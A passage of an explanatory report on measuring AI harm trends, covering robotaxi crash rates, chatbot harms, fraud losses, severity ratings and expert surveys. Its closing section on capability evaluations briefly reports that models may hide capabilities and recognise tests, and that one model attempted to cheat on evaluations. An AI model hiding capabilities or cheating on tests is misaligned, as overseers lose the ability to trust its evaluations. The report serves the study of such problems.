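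### A change in the crash rules

The crash counts have a more serious problem, which Mengesha and colleagues don't mention. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. For example, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, companies no longer had to report a crash in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car and caused less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequences. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the regulator wanted to filter out many cases in which a stationary car was hit, because "fender benders" had seldom helped its investigations. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash.

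The 2025 count therefore leaves out crashes that would have been in the 2024 count. Mengesha and colleagues gave both counts an uncertainty factor of only 1.1, which allows for errors of about 10%.

The number of crashes missing from the reports is unknown. If the true rate had stayed at 9.4 all year, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes, around 740 more than companies reported. The industry had probably driven about 40 million of those miles before the rule changed, so to explain the whole gap, the new rule would have had to remove about half of all later crashes from the reports. That fraction would be about two-thirds if Waymo's share was 49%, or 30% if it was 68%.

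A 30% reduction is quite plausible, because most of the crashes in these reports are slight. Waymo says that in 41% of the collisions it has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimates that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined on public roads were serious enough for a police report. The overall crash rate probably did fall in 2025, but the evidence is much weaker than a weight of 91% suggests.

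The rule change has much less effect on injury crashes. Waymo reports that its cars had been in 0.71 injury crashes per million driverless miles by March 2026, and 0.67 by June. These rates cover all its driving to date, so they change slowly. The difference implies about 25 injury crashes in the 51 million miles driven from April to June, or 0.5 per million.

Part of that improvement comes from a change in where the cars drove. Waymo estimates how often human drivers would have crashed in the same places, and this benchmark also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77. For the latest quarter's miles alone it is about 3.2, which suggests more of the new driving was in safer places. Chance also matters with so few crashes. The injury crash data therefore support the claim that the cars aren't getting more dangerous, but one quarter is too short to show how fast they are improving.

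### Compared with human drivers

A self-driving car's effect on road safety is hard to judge from its crash rate without a comparison to human drivers. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and includes crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
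| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The reported crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are not directly comparable, because crashes are counted differently. Self-driving cars have 5.5 reported crashes per million miles. National figures for 2022 show 5.9 million police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles, which makes self-driving cars look nearly three times as dangerous. But companies must report bumps that no human driver would report to the police. The national figure also counts a collision between two cars once. Counting vehicles, as the self-driving figures do, raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3.

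Waymo therefore uses more serious outcomes, counts vehicles on both sides of the comparison, and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

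Waymo has an interest in the result, but its inputs are public and journals have peer-reviewed its methods. IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion using crashes serious enough for a police report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the IIHS rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available, so its study doesn't show whether other companies' self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

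The two studies disagree about San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo's crash rate to be 35% below that of human drivers there, 76% below in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes, covers more miles and uses Waymo's adjusted benchmark. Waymo's advantage in a city can depend a lot on which crashes one counts.

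Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark does not include motorways either. The result may not hold for a snowy rural road at night.

### Net harm

Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would consider net harm, meaning the harm involving AI minus the harm that would have happened without it. If r₀ is the harm rate of whatever the AI system replaces, then

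Net harm = E × (r − r₀)

For Waymo's injury crashes, this is 271.3 × (0.67 − 3.77), or −841. Its cars were in about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 1,023. Waymo (2026) converts this difference into injuries prevented by assuming at least one injured person per crash.

An incident database would record only the 182 injury crashes. If Waymo doubled its mileage at the same crash rates, both the recorded injury crashes and the crashes avoided would double. A rise in recorded harm from self-driving cars can therefore be a sign that the roads are becoming safer.

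The calculation assumes that every mile in a Waymo replaces a mile driven by an average person, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. If only half the miles replaced human driving, the net reduction would be about 330 injury crashes instead of 841. If less than about 18% did, there would be no net reduction.

Chatbots have no comparable r₀. Someone who gets a bad reply late at night might otherwise have called a crisis line, talked to a friend or spoken to nobody. A good reply may also prevent a death, which Mengesha and colleagues' count of undesired replies doesn't include. These data can't show whether chatbots increase or reduce self-harm overall.

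### What "Mitigating" does not mean

Estimated total harm grew from one year to the next in both cases, by about 67% for undesired conversations and 90% for reported crashes, although the class name "Mitigating" can suggest that a problem is shrinking. When exposure triples, total harm falls only if the harm rate falls by more than two-thirds. A regulator who relaxed because a harm was classed as "Mitigating" might have more victims to deal with each year.

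Mengesha and colleagues say this themselves, and add that a harm's class does not indicate its size. A Concentrating harm that affects many people may need attention sooner than an Escalating one that affects few. They also write that a Mitigating trend suggests safeguards are working, but a shift towards safer uses or a decline in reporting could also produce that class. For chatbots, the evidence for a safeguard is fairly good because the fall coincides with new models. For self-driving cars, the new reporting rule may account for part of the fall.

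*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a scheme that considers the level of harm as well as its direction, with phases ranging from "No Evidenced Occurrence" to "Rare and Mitigated". The "Endemic and Unmitigated" phase describes incidents whose rate, adjusted for exposure, remains steadily high. Mengesha and colleagues' method would label such a harm Unclassifiable because its rate is flat. The two schemes would work well together, though the phase scheme requires someone to decide what counts as a high rate.

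### Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Mengesha and colleagues abstained in several other cases, including cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams. Their attempt to study wrongful arrests shows how little data there can be even when the government is using the AI system. They asked how many of the people arrested by US state or local police on a facial recognition lead had been misidentified by the software.

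The AI Incident Database had six matching entries for 2022, covering six arrests, and six for 2024, covering between 15 and 71 arrests. The American Civil Liberties Union documented only two cases in each of those years. These numbers include only arrests that reached a court or the press. They also compare 2022 with 2024, while the intended comparison was between 2024 and 2025.

Exposure was also hard to estimate. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police make most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of cities whose police use the technology, which was 20% in 2020, the last year with data. They extended the trend to estimate 27% for 2024 and 32% for 2025, with a range of 25% to 56% for 2025.

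Even an accurate count of cities would be a poor denominator, because it doesn't reflect how often police in each city run searches. Police searches on one commercial service doubled in a year. Mengesha and colleagues judged that exposure was rising, but with low confidence because the figures after 2020 are extrapolations. They couldn't tell whether wrongful arrests were rising faster than exposure, so they left the case unclassified.

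They suggest asking experts for estimates or requiring police to disclose the data. To answer the question as they wrote it, each police force would have to publish, for at least two years, how many arrests followed a facial recognition lead and how many of those were of the wrong person. Publishing the number of searches would also help, by showing whether police were making more arrests per search. Arrests of the wrong person are the hardest to count, because a force may drop a case without recording that the software's match was wrong. Someone independent would therefore have to review a sample of the dropped cases.

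## Whether each incident does more harm

Counts of crashes or undesired chatbot replies give every event equal weight. To tell whether incidents are getting worse, analysts need a measure of severity, such as deaths and injuries, financial losses, or a score on a rating scale.

Deaths are easy to define but too rare in most kinds of AI incident to reveal a trend. Injuries are more common, and other fields have scales for rating their severity. US police use the KABCO scale, which runs from K for a death to O for no apparent injury. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends similar scales for AI incidents.

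Estimates of financial loss depend on which costs people include. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 3,611 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 about ransomware, software that locks a computer system until the owner pays. Reported losses came to $32 million, or less than $9,000 per complaint on average. The FBI warns that this total is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and because some victims report no loss at all.

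Rating scales can also cover harms without a price, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, but their levels are broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" means 1–99 casualties or a loss of $1–100 million, and "severe" goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion. An incident that kills 200 people therefore gets the same rating as one that kills 200,000. A rating of 4 is also worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average of ratings is hard to interpret.

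### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The main source of severity ratings for AI incidents is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates ten kinds of harm:

- physical harm
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to property
- financial loss
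- environmental damage
- toxic or malicious content
- differential treatment
- violations of human or civil rights
- harm to democratic norms
- loss of privacy

The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adapts them from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US research centre, and adds measurable criteria. As of 2024, only 214 incidents in the database had labels from CSET's taxonomy, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. A language model can label every incident in the database.

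The ten ratings don't add up to a total. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* doesn't claim that a given level is equally bad for different kinds of harm, so a 3 for privacy may be much less serious than a 3 for physical harm.

Analysts can also look for a trend in many different series. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a version of the data with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, giving 30 ratings per incident, or 44,940 for 1,498 incidents. If an analyst tested all 30 series for a trend at the usual 5% significance level, one or two would typically appear statistically significant by chance.

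The tracker shows severity over time in interactive charts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year, and that only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1.

The first finding may be due to a change in the mix of incidents. A car crash gets a 1 for toxic content because it involves none, while a sexual deepfake gets a higher rating. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. Suppose every deepfake rates a 3 for toxic content and everything else rates a 1. If deepfakes grew from 10% to 50% of incidents, the average would rise from 1.2 to 2 without any deepfake being worse than before.

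In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the number of incidents with moderate or high ratings for several kinds of harm almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. But Booth reports that the total number of incidents was growing by about 50% a year at the time, so the share with such ratings rose by about a third at most.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reported that high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk rose dramatically in 2024. This could simply reflect the growth of the products involved, since the same fault in a chatbot exposes more people when the chatbot has more users.

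### How well two experts agreed

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for the ten kinds of harm, which made 100 pairs of ratings. They followed the same instructions as the language model and used no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one rating for each item.

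Before the discussion, their agreement on severity was only "fair", with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31. This statistic gives each pair of ratings a penalty equal to the square of the gap between them. A 2 against a 3 has a penalty of 1, and a 1 against a 4 has a penalty of 9. Kappa compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance, which comes from pairing the two reviewers' ratings at random:

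κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A kappa of 0.31 means the reviewers' average penalty was 69% of what chance would produce.

Raters can have a low kappa even if they usually agree. Suppose two people rate 100 items, and each gives 90 items a 1 and ten items a 3, but they give a 3 to only four of the same items. They agree on 88 items. Their average penalty is 0.48, compared with 0.72 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.33. They agree on most of the trivial cases, but they disagree on 12 of the 16 items that at least one of them rated 3, and these serious cases matter more for a severity trend.

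The Initiative also compared eight language models with the consensus ratings. On severity, several models agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is weak evidence that the models' ratings are accurate, because the reviewers' own agreement was low, at 0.31. The test was also a little easier for the models, since the reviewers had already settled their differences in the consensus. The study used only ten incidents and two reviewers, so a larger one could find quite different levels of agreement.

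Random errors in the ratings needn't hide a trend in the average, because they largely cancel out over hundreds of incidents. Counts of severe incidents are more easily distorted. Suppose a database has 400 incidents in one year and 600 in the next, with eight severe incidents in each. If the model rates all eight correctly but wrongly rates 2% of the others as severe, it will count about 16 severe incidents in the first year and 20 in the second, a 25% rise even though the true number hasn't changed.

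### Replacing the rating model

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and they can change when a different model does the rating. The Initiative plans to replace the tracker's current model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, after finding that two newer ones did as well or better on most of its tests. Suppose the new model rates one incident in five a level higher than Sonnet 4 would. If it rated only new incidents, average severity would jump by 0.2 as soon as the Initiative switched.

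To avoid such a break, the Initiative will have the new model rate every incident again. It did the same a year earlier, when it replaced a 0–10 scale with the current 1–5 scale, according to *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025). Rating everything again makes the years comparable, but a rise in severity that appeared in Sonnet 4's ratings might disappear from the new ones, and nobody could be sure which ratings were right.

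Publishing both models' ratings of the same incidents would at least show how much of a trend depends on the model. Human experts could also rate a larger sample from each year, without being told the year. If the model's ratings rose over time and the experts' didn't, the trend would probably come from the model.

A model can also give different answers about the same incident. When the Initiative ran each model three times on the same incidents, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average across five sets of labels. The figure for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 was 69%. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. The Initiative warns that language models sometimes use only a narrow part of a scale, which would make a real change in severity look smaller.

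### Losses from investment fraud

Fraud has better severity data than most AI harms because victims report their losses in dollars. Investment fraud is the costliest type in the FBI's figures. The victim typically sends money to a fake trading platform, sees invented profits and then can't withdraw anything.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39,570 | $4.57 billion | $115,500 |
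| 2024 | 47,919 | $6.57 billion | $137,100 |
| 2025 | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |

Between 2024 and 2025, complaints rose by 52% and losses by 32%, so the average loss per complaint fell by 14%. Total losses grew because more people complained. The average loss had risen by 19% the year before, so in 2025 it was close to its 2023 level.

Among people who complained of investment fraud, the average loss fell overall but rose for those aged 60 and over, from about $194,000 to $208,000. For everyone else, including people who didn't give their age, it fell from about $123,000 to $91,500.

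Changes in reporting could explain part of the fall. Suppose that each year 100,000 people lose $10,000 and 10,000 people lose $500,000. In the first year, 5% of the first group and 40% of the second complain, which gives 9,000 complaints with an average loss of about $228,000. The next year, 10% of the first group complain and nothing else changes. Complaints rise to 14,000, and the average loss falls to $150,000.

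Total losses reported to the FBI also grew by $2.1 billion, or about $83,000 for each of the 25,065 additional complaints. Better reporting of small losses can't explain all of that growth. Either more people lost large sums, or more of the people who lost large sums reported them.

### Whether AI makes fraud costlier

In 2025 the FBI began labelling complaints that refer to AI. There were 22,364 of them, with an average loss of about $39,900, almost double the $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this gap exists because investment fraud, which has larger average losses, makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the average is about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,000 for the rest.

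Comparing complaints about the same type of crime gives mixed results:

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $122,500 |
| Tech support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $30,400 | $40,400 |

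Losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money, are higher when the complaint mentions AI. The same is true of investment fraud, but losses from tech support and romance scams are lower when the complaint mentions AI.

Even for investment fraud, the gap doesn't show that AI raises losses. The label depends on what victims write, and the FBI believes that many don't realise AI was involved, so the unlabelled group probably includes many frauds that used it. A complaint about a fake AI trading program could also get the label even if the fraudster never used AI, since the FBI's definition covers any reference to AI.

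Higher losses could also be associated with mentions of AI even if AI made no difference to how much each victim paid. A person who has lost their life savings may investigate more thoroughly, and so be more likely to discover that a celebrity's endorsement was a deepfake. Fraudsters may also reserve their most elaborate methods for people with the most money.

A few very large losses could also produce the gap. The difference of about $28,000 per complaint adds up to $123 million across all 4,356 complaints, so a dozen losses of $10 million would nearly account for it. The label is also new, so the 2025 average can't be compared with earlier years. A better study would have investigators, not victims, establish whether the fraudster used AI, and then compare victims of similar age and wealth.

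### Why deepfake investment scams remain unclassified

Mengesha and colleagues tried to apply their method to investment scams with AI-made video, images or voices. They asked how many of the US residents exposed to such scams lose money each year. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but the 2025 entries could involve anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims.

Mengesha and colleagues used FBI data to make a rough estimate of the trend. About 85% of investment-fraud complaints in 2024 and 2025 involved cryptocurrency scams, which they say the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Scaling up the cryptocurrency complaints to account for this gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in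 2025, though nobody knows how many of them saw a deepfake.

Exposure is even harder to measure, because no source counts the scam adverts and messages people see. Security companies report large increases, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres between 2024 and 2025, but these figures come from other settings and may partly reflect better detection. Mengesha and colleagues thought exposure was probably growing faster than harm, which would mean people were getting better at avoiding the scams, but they judged the evidence too weak for a classification.

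A classification wouldn't have settled the question of severity anyway, because their question is about how many people lose money, not how much they lose. The number of victims per scam attempt could fall while the average victim lost more.

### When a few losses dominate

Average losses can be misleading when a few cases account for much of the total. Suppose 100 companies each lose $1 million to AI-related incidents. If one more company loses $1 billion, the average loss rises from $1 million to about $10.9 million, although the first 100 losses haven't changed. The median, the middle value when the losses are in order of size, stays at $1 million.

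Cybercrime losses are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses raise the average far above the median. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches in which the average loss was 47 times the median. For cyber extortion, the average was about 60 times the median.

The average harm per incident can rise just because there are more incidents. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied how many people's personal details were lost in each data breach. They found that the probability of losing at least V people's details was roughly proportional to 1/V^0.7. A breach ten times as large is therefore only about five times as rare, so the largest breaches make up most of the total. The more breaches there are, the more likely it is that they include a very large one that raises the average.

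With that distribution, total losses grow faster than the number of breaches. If breaches happen at a steady rate, a period twice as long has about 2.7 times the total losses, so the average loss per breach is about a third higher. The average rises because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous breach. A database that doubled its yearly count of such incidents could show the same rise in average severity even if the underlying distribution of severity hadn't changed.

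Some distributions have no finite average unless losses have an upper limit. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) estimates such a limit. In one of its models, the largest possible breach is 152 million records and the average large breach is 3.1 million, with a standard deviation of 13 million. A higher maximum would raise the average, even if no breach of that size had ever occurred.

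Analysts can avoid some of these problems by reporting the median loss, the largest loss, and the number of losses above a fixed threshold. The median shows what a typical incident costs but stays the same if the worst losses double. The largest loss captures that change, but it also tends to rise as the number of incidents grows. A count above a threshold uses more of the data, though the threshold should rise with inflation. The FBI already publishes some counts of this kind. In 2025, 12,444 complainants aged 60 and over lost more than $100,000, about 6% of all complainants in that age group. The group's average loss was $38,500.

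### How much data a trend needs

For the 719 data breaches, the standard deviation of the losses was 7.5 times the average. Dividing by the square root of 719 gives a standard error of about 28% of the average. The average losses in two years with 719 breaches each could easily differ by half through chance. Detecting a 20% change in the average would take roughly 11,000 breaches a year, and possibly many more, because the standard deviation depends on a few extreme cases.

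Counting incidents above a threshold requires fewer large losses, but large losses are rare by definition. As a rule of thumb, two counts differ by more than chance if the gap between them is at least twice the square root of their sum. A doubling from 12 to 24 just meets this test, as do a 50% rise from 40 to 60 and a 20% rise from 220 to 264. If one incident in 100 passes the threshold, a database needs about 1,200 incidents in the first year to detect a doubling, and the AI Incident Database has 362 for 2025.

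*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* finds no trend in the monthly number of self-driving vehicle incidents, but a slight upward trend when it gives more weight to the more severe ones. If there were no trend, a result at least that strong would occur about 8% of the time. The paper suggests that incidents may be shifting towards greater harm. But 96% of them were negligible or minor, and only three reached "substantial" (each with a weight of 10), which is far too few to establish that the worst incidents are becoming more common.

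With enough data, it is possible to find a trend among the largest incidents that looking only at typical ones could miss. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) tracks the size that only the largest 10% of breaches exceed. That threshold rose significantly for hacks, but not for accidental disclosures, insider leaks or lost hardware. The frequency of breaches of at least a million records also grew significantly faster than that of breaches of at least 10,000.

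### What experts expect

There are no severity data for disasters that haven't happened, so researchers ask experts. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

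The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts rated severity only for those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels to show how likely they thought each outcome was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the highest-rated risks.

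| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five were above 10%, but none fell below 5%. Average severity on the five-point scale dropped by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk.

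The probabilities for different risks can't be added together. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one catastrophe could make others more likely. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks would become catastrophic.

The experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, so the averages may also depend heavily on a minority of them. If one expert in five answered 80% and the others answered 5%, the average would be 20%, although nobody gave that answer, and the median would be 5%.

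There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and many may have chosen that work because they were already worried. In earlier forecasting studies, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a good track record did. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". Agreement that loose is compatible with a true probability of 2% where the experts estimated 20%. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe; one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

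Two experts could also rate a risk "catastrophic" for very different reasons, one because they expected costly fraud and the other because they expected a pandemic. The category includes both a loss of just over $100 billion and a million deaths, which treats each death as equivalent to $100,000. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during pilot testing because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

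The comparison between scenarios is also rough, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations in a single sentence. One expert may have imagined mandatory safety tests and another a voluntary code. The risks with the highest starting probabilities had the largest reductions, but they also had the most room to fall.

Experts in the survey rated the total harm from each risk over five years, so they could choose "catastrophic" whether they expected one huge disaster or millions of small incidents. Their answers therefore don't show whether they expect the average incident to become more harmful. A question about the worst single event would come closer to measuring that. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating such surveys as AI capabilities change, and asking the same people again would help separate changes in expert opinion from changes in who answered.

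## Capability evaluations: hazards that have not yet caused harm

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, ideally before anyone uses it to cause harm. Testers may ask a model exam questions or set it a task on a computer. They may also run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. Experts can use the results when they estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

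A pass shows that the model can do the task under the testers' conditions, which may include many attempts or no safeguards. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt or better tools might have produced a pass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. Results can also depend on scoring rules. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

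### From a passed test to an attack

Suppose a model passes a test of knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Before anybody comes to harm, a person has to get access to the model and intend to misuse it. They have to get past its safeguards, have the skill and materials to act on its answers, and defeat any defences. With invented numbers, a year might look like this:

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
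|---|---|---|
| Access | | 10 million |
| Intent | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Safeguards | 5% | 5 |
| Skill and materials | 10% | 0.5 |
| Defences | 20% | 0.1 |

That is one successful attack every ten years on average. The test is mainly evidence about the skill step. If a better model raised the share with enough skill from 10% to 30%, attacks would triple. If someone published a reliable way around the safeguards, attacks would rise twentyfold, to two a year, without any change in the model's test scores.

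The steps also affect each other. Someone with a biology degree can disguise a dangerous question more easily and make better use of the answer, so they are more likely than average to get through both steps. A more helpful model may also lead people to try who would never have tried alone. Wisakanto and colleagues trace hazards along pathways like this one. Because there is so little historical data, they ask assessors to estimate likelihoods only within broad bands, such as powers of ten.

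### How fast test scores are rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by six points a year.

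Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the new score is higher than the earlier trend predicted. The 11.5-point rise in five months is about twice what that trend would have produced.

METR measures progress in a more concrete unit, the time human experts take to do a task. It pays experts to do software, machine learning and security tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the chance of success at any task length. A model's "time horizon" is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can safely work alone.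 The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person would.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later results from METR's data. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, because few of METR's tasks were too long for the model to complete. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

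*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on tasks with answers a computer can check. They did much worse at designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of their designs useful.

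### Why points on an index are not units of risk

Percentage differences between these scores do not measure how much more capable or dangerous a model is, because they depend on the scale Epoch AI chose when it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A score of 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would have 74 and 50, a gap of 48%.

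Subtracting one score from another is safer than dividing, but the difference can still be hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. A small gain on a benchmark may be a large gain in practice, or the reverse.

Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed. A model that manages each stage half the time completes the whole attack about once in 1,000 tries. A model that manages each stage 90% of the time completes it about once in three. An index that recorded steady progress from 50% to 90% would give little warning of this jump in completed attacks. Conversely, if the stage that stops attackers is obtaining a restricted material, the model could get much better at the other nine stages without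 enabling any more attacks.

How reliable a model has to be also depends on the type of harm. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon more than doubled, but the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time rose only from 49 minutes to 70. Someone who can retry freely, such as a fraudster sending messages, benefits from the gain at 50%, while someone with only one chance benefits mainly from the smaller gain at 80%.

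High scores don't always carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

An experiment can show what a gap in scores means in practice, at least for one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. METR randomly assigned each researcher either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which are 7.5 points apart on the index. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The same gap might speed up a weapons project by a different amount, and measuring that would require a trial with a task closer to the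 harm.

### Domains, models and people

Many AI companies set danger thresholds, levels of capability that call for stricter safeguards. Besides counting dangerous capabilities and the systems that have them, analysts can count the people with access to such a system. In this invented example, a second dangerous capability appears, more companies catch up, and one of them publishes its model for anyone to download:

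| Count | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains in which some model is above the threshold | 1 | 2 | 2-fold |
| Models above a threshold | 2 | 8 | 4-fold |
| People who can use one without safeguards | 5,000 | 2 million | 400-fold |

The number of domains measures how many new kinds of harm have become possible. The number of models indicates how many developers need effective safeguards, since attackers can choose the model with the weakest ones. The number of people is the closest of the three to a measure of exposure, and it can grow enormously while the other two barely change. It is also the hardest to determine, because people can download models without registering.

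All three counts depend on thresholds that companies can change. Anthropic, for example, updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons in its August report. Such a change could make the number of threshold crossings rise or fall even if the models' capabilities stayed the same.

Even with a fixed threshold, experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. An analyst could therefore count zero or one in that domain for the same models, depending on whose judgement they used.

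Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most for the third count. Users can remove their safeguards, and the developer can't take the models back. These models trail the best closed ones, and the ECI gives a rough measure of how far behind they are. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 146 in November 2025, a level that two OpenAI models had passed in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level. Given the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone, the delay could be anywhere from three to seven months.

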